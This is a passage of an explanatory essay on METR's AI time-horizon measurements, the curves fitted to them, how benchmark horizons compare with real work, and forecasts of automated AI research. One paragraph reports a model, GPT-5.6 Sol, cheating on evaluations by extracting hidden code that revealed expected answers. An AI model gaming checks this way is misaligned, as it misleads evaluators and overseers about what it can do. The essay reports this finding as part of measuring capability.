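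Other agents can also make planning easier. If a supplier signs a contract to deliver parts every month, the planner no longer has to forecast that supply. Partners who know the plan can report problems and adjust their own work to fit it. How far ahead an AI can usefully plan therefore depends partly on whether people will make such agreements with it and keep them.

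## What search costs imply for forecasts of long-horizon agency

Most people who forecast when AI will do months of work on its own start from the *time horizon*, METR's measure of how long a task an AI can complete, rather than from search costs. The growth of the time horizon is the nearest thing we have to a test of the argument that exponential search costs will keep AI from planning far ahead. The test is indirect because METR measures tasks by how many hours they take humans, not by how many planning steps they require.

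### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's task set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR times the tasks. Skilled professionals attempt each task, typically about four times in total, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid measurement and uses an expert's estimate. An AI then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or failure.

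METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the AI's chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half when t equals h, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h/4^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1.

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours. METR says agents usually finish several times faster, partly because they take fewer actions. An agent may write a program in one go that a person would build through repeated edits. The same task can therefore have a different depth for an agent than for a person, and we can't infer either depth from the task's length in human hours.

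A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear goals and no other people involved, so a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire rather than for someone who already knows the project. Other kinds of work give very different results. In January 2026, one of the method's main developers wrote in a note for METR that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

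### The record since March 2025

METR's first paper, in March 2025, found that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. METR enlarged the task set in January 2026. A trend line through the new data gives a doubling time of about four months, according to *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.

| Reported | System | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes |
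| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a work week |

The later figures are much less certain because few tasks remained that the models couldn't do. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

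*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from press coverage of the update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) also gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, citing The Information. A seven-month doubling time means growth of about 3.3 times a year, and 3.6 months means about tenfold. The table fits the faster rate, because going from 59 minutes to 40 hours takes 5.3 doublings and the two reports were 20 months apart, which is about 3.8 months per doubling.

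The models did worse on tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new AI tests, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No program can mark either task, so developers can't easily train models on thousands of examples, as they can with code.

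A model can also pass automatic marking without doing the task. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts.

### The half-life model

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for how success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. This is the p^n formula with minutes in place of steps. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

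S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

T works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a T of one day has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

Setting S(t) to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of T × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32T. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about 0.25 of its 50% horizon. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise in the data.

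For a horizon of T minutes, the failure rate per minute is ln 2 / T, so doubling the horizon requires halving the failure rate. A horizon of 59 minutes implies a 1.2% chance of failure per minute, and one of 40 hours implies 0.03%. On this model, AI went from one-hour tasks to week-long tasks by becoming about 40 times less likely to fail in any given minute, without having to search a tree that grew exponentially with task length.

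Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports a new analysis that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which success falls as 2^(−(t/T)^k). The half-life model is the case where k is 1. If k is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as a task goes on. k was below 1 for every AI in the data, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people.

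These curves agree at the 50% horizon but differ widely elsewhere. The table shows what each implies for an AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of completing a 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 0.1% |
| METR's logistic curve, β = 1 | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 9% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 6% |

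If horizons double every 3.6 months and the curve keeps its shape, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about two years after the 50% horizon on the first two curves, and about three years after it on the third. The data don't show which curve is right. In Ord's comparison, the logistic curve fit slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull's 99% horizons were a twentieth as long. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths.

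The logistic curve can also give odd results. In a March 2026 note, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the failures on short tasks, the best-fitting curve is steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

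The choice of curve matters less for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared a curve that assumes a constant failure rate with METR's method on a set of mathematical programming problems. The two gave closely matching rankings and horizons of similar size.

### Do agents become more reliable as they go?

A k below 1 can mean that an agent is less likely to fail late in a task than early on, but differences between tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. The agent then completes 25% of ten-hour tasks and 12.5% of 20-hour tasks, while a single constant rate that matched the ten-hour figure would give 6% for 20-hour tasks. The success rate falls more slowly in the mixed case because almost all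 the long tasks that the agent completes are of the easier kind.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve can't separate these explanations. When β is 1 or less, the failure rate within each task could be constant or even rising. Running the same task several times provides more information. If the failure rate in each task is constant, requiring four successes in a row should make the 50% horizon four times shorter. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the horizon became only about 2.3 times shorter. In Zhao's model, this implies that the failure rate rises as a task goes on, which is the opposite of Ord's conclusion.

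But this inference assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption in four experiments with two open reasoning models, by doubling the number of steps requested and comparing accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. The models were less accurate on those steps in the longer version every time, mostly because the longer prompt contained longer lists. Long tasks may therefore be harder from the start, and neither a rising nor a falling failure rate is well established.

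The repeated runs show that failures are not mostly random. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if each task's chance of success were exactly what METR's curve predicts, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual share is 83%. An agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so a 50% horizon describes a mix of tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't.

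### Three predictions about growth

If AI planned by unguided search, it could search a fixed number of steps deeper each year. If each step also stood for a fixed amount of human work, horizons would grow by the same number of hours each year. But the longest horizon rose by about an hour between 2019 and early 2025, and by more than a day between the end of 2025 and November 2026. In a 2025 paper, METR had already found that an exponential fitted the record much better than a straight line.

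If the failure rate halves at regular intervals, the length of tasks AI can complete grows exponentially. The half-life model doesn't require the halvings to be regular, but they appear to have been roughly regular so far.

Better recovery from errors could make the horizon grow even faster. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake in every ten hours' worth of human work and repairs half of them in time. Its 50% horizon is about 14 hours. If the share it repairs rises by ten percentage points a year, the horizon grows to 17, 23, 35 and 69 hours, then becomes unlimited in the fifth year, even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues for this reason that each doubling eventually becomes easier than the last, and that this has already begun for software that is easy to check. On projects with steps nobody can check, the share of repaired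 mistakes can't reach 100%, so growth would slow again.

The data are strong evidence against horizons growing linearly in hours, but they can't rule out linear growth in planning depth. If each further step of planning doubles the time a person needs, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months corresponds to only 3.3 more steps a year. Horizons would then grow as fast as the computation available for search. The tenfold yearly growth in horizons matches the growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate, but this may be a coincidence, since horizons previously grew only about threefold a year. Planning depth is also unlikely to explain the length of projects such as writing a C compiler, which take people months because they have many parts.

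It is harder to tell exponential growth from something faster. The doubling time has fallen from seven months to less than four, as it would if each doubling were easier than the last, but a single speedup around 2024, when developers began training models to reason, would look much the same. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four growth models that fit the data about equally well but give very different forecasts. According to METR's January note, most of the longer tasks have only estimated human completion times, so a consistent error in those estimates could look like acceleration.

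Another year of data may not show whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, a constant doubling time of 3.6 months leads to about 12 work weeks by the end of 2027. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches about 19 work weeks. METR's error bars have usually covered a factor of two in each direction, which is wider than the gap between those forecasts. Yet only the shrinking doubling time would lead to an unlimited horizon, which it would reach in three years.

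### How robust the trend is

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by letting that amount vary, and found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Their version predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's baseline on all 12 measures they used.

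They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that difficulty could again be unusually flat or steep for longer tasks. If month-long software projects are hardly more difficult for an AI than week-long ones, a small improvement could extend the horizon from a week to a month. If they are much more difficult, the horizon could stall even as models continued to improve.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) focuses on errors in the human task times. Allowing for these errors widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. None of these changed the doubling time by 10% or more. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole trend up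 or down without changing its slope.

METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, but this has not been tested. If it did, it underestimated the length of those tasks relative to the easier ones, and the true doubling time differs from its estimate.

### Benchmarks and real work

The largest dispute is about whether horizons measured on benchmarks apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also estimates that the best model available on September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours by METR's standard, or 133 times OpenAI's figure. That implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

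Naam reconstructed the horizons on the benchmark side of the comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, so they are not METR measurements. An addendum responds to critics of using the index this way. The two sides may also count human time differently. An employee who knows the code may finish in one hour a job that would take a newcomer four, so the same task counts as shorter inside the company.

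OpenAI's report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), gives a higher figure for moderate reliability. In October, its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours. A constant failure rate would make the 80% horizon almost an hour. We would expect Naam's much lower figure if agents do some kinds of work easily and almost always fail at others. OpenAI reports 79% success at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code that serves models.

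Naam concludes that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. OpenAI's figures for two-to-four-hour tasks suggest faster progress. Success on them was only 23% in March, so the odds of success nearly tripled in seven months. On METR's curve with β = 1, the horizon grows by the same factor as the odds, which gives a doubling time of about 4.6 months. This estimate is rough because the mix of tasks that researchers gave the agents may have changed, but it suggests that horizons for real work can be much shorter than METR's and still grow at a similar rate.

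For software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, Greenblatt estimated a 50% horizon about 20 times METR's, or between a month and several years as of March 2026. An agent can write tests for such a task and revise its program until it passes them, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. For typical tasks inside AI companies, Greenblatt estimated horizons a half to a third as long as METR's, a much smaller gap than Naam's.

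Greenblatt also found that judgment was improving more slowly than other skills. When Greenblatt tried to automate small safety research projects, the main obstacle was that agents made poor choices or rated poor results as good. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar result at the research organisation Epoch AI, where six models attempted tasks from Epoch's own work and none met the standard it expects of employees.

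Estimates of AI's time horizon in 2026 range from minutes to years. They differ partly because they require different levels of reliability, but much of the variation corresponds to how easily the agent can check its work.

### What long runs cost

An agent with a low chance of success can try a task repeatedly, but the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the task's length. On the half-life model, a task of length t takes 2^(t/T) attempts on average, where T is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord's rule of thumb is that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, which also squares the average number of attempts.

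Suppose each attempt by an AI agent costs a hundredth of what a person would charge for the same task. The agent is cheaper as long as it needs fewer than 100 attempts, so it can compete on tasks of up to 6.6 half-lives, or about 106 hours if the half-life is 16 hours. Making the agent ten times cheaper raises the limit to about 159 hours, while halving its failure rate raises it to about 213 hours.

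This calculation assumes that checking uses no resources and that attempts succeed or fail independently. Since agents tend to fail the same tasks every time, more attempts may achieve less than the formula suggests. But the amount of search needed grows much more slowly if the agent can check its work at each stage and save its progress.

Horizons could also be growing partly because developers spend more on each run, a question that METR's David Rein discusses in episode 47 of AXRP (2026). If so, some of the progress would stop when budgets stopped growing. In his estimates for easily checked software, Greenblatt assumes that the agent may spend about as much as a person would cost. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. A tenfold increase from that level would be hard to justify for most work.

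### How forecasters use horizons

The simplest way to forecast is to extend the trend. In a 2025 paper, METR predicted a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach that length in the middle of 2027.

Even short extrapolations have gone wrong. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The November figure of one work week (40 hours) is at the top of that range. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the forecast already looked much too conservative.

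Longer forecasts depend mainly on the shape of the curve. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, used a model in which one setting controls how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. METR pointed out in a January note that changing this setting can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

The project's latest forecast relies much less on time horizons. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Three months earlier, the one who expected the fastest progress had given even odds that the first milestone would come before 2029.

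Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given an effect that large by November less than a 4% chance.

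They then projected this forward in several ways. Extending the recent growth in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated gave late 2027, and extending its employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that matched the 1.7 estimate, gave February 2027, or later if they also assumed a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

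With all of these methods, outsiders can't check the estimate that changed the forecast most, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Research taste is also a kind of value function, since it estimates which lines of work will succeed before anyone has tried them. An AI with poor taste has to run many more experiments, each of which may take days and a lot of computing power. The forecast for 2027 requires taste to keep improving quickly, but models were weakest at this kind of judgment in METR's November tests. Faster progress on checkable work could help, because it lets an AI run more experiments and learn from the results.

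### What each view predicts for 2027

The first four rows start from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and apply to tasks like METR's. The first row extends the growth in hours over the previous year, and the fifth row extends the growth in OpenAI's odds of success since March.

| View | Prediction for the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| Unguided search, with horizons growing linearly in hours | About two work weeks |
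| Failure rates halve every seven months, as in 2019–2025 | About three and a half work weeks |
| Failure rates halve every 3.6 months | About 12 work weeks |
| Better recovery makes each doubling 10% quicker than the last | About 19 work weeks |
| OpenAI's internal results continue to improve at the same rate | 87% success on research tasks of two to four hours |
| Naam | No figure, but horizons for real work far below those that METR's trend or *AI 2027* implies |
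| Greenblatt of Redwood Research | Horizons beyond the years to decades expected by the end of 2026 on easily checked software, with slower progress in judgment |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers has probably arrived, and there is a 35–65% chance that AI can automate all white-collar work |
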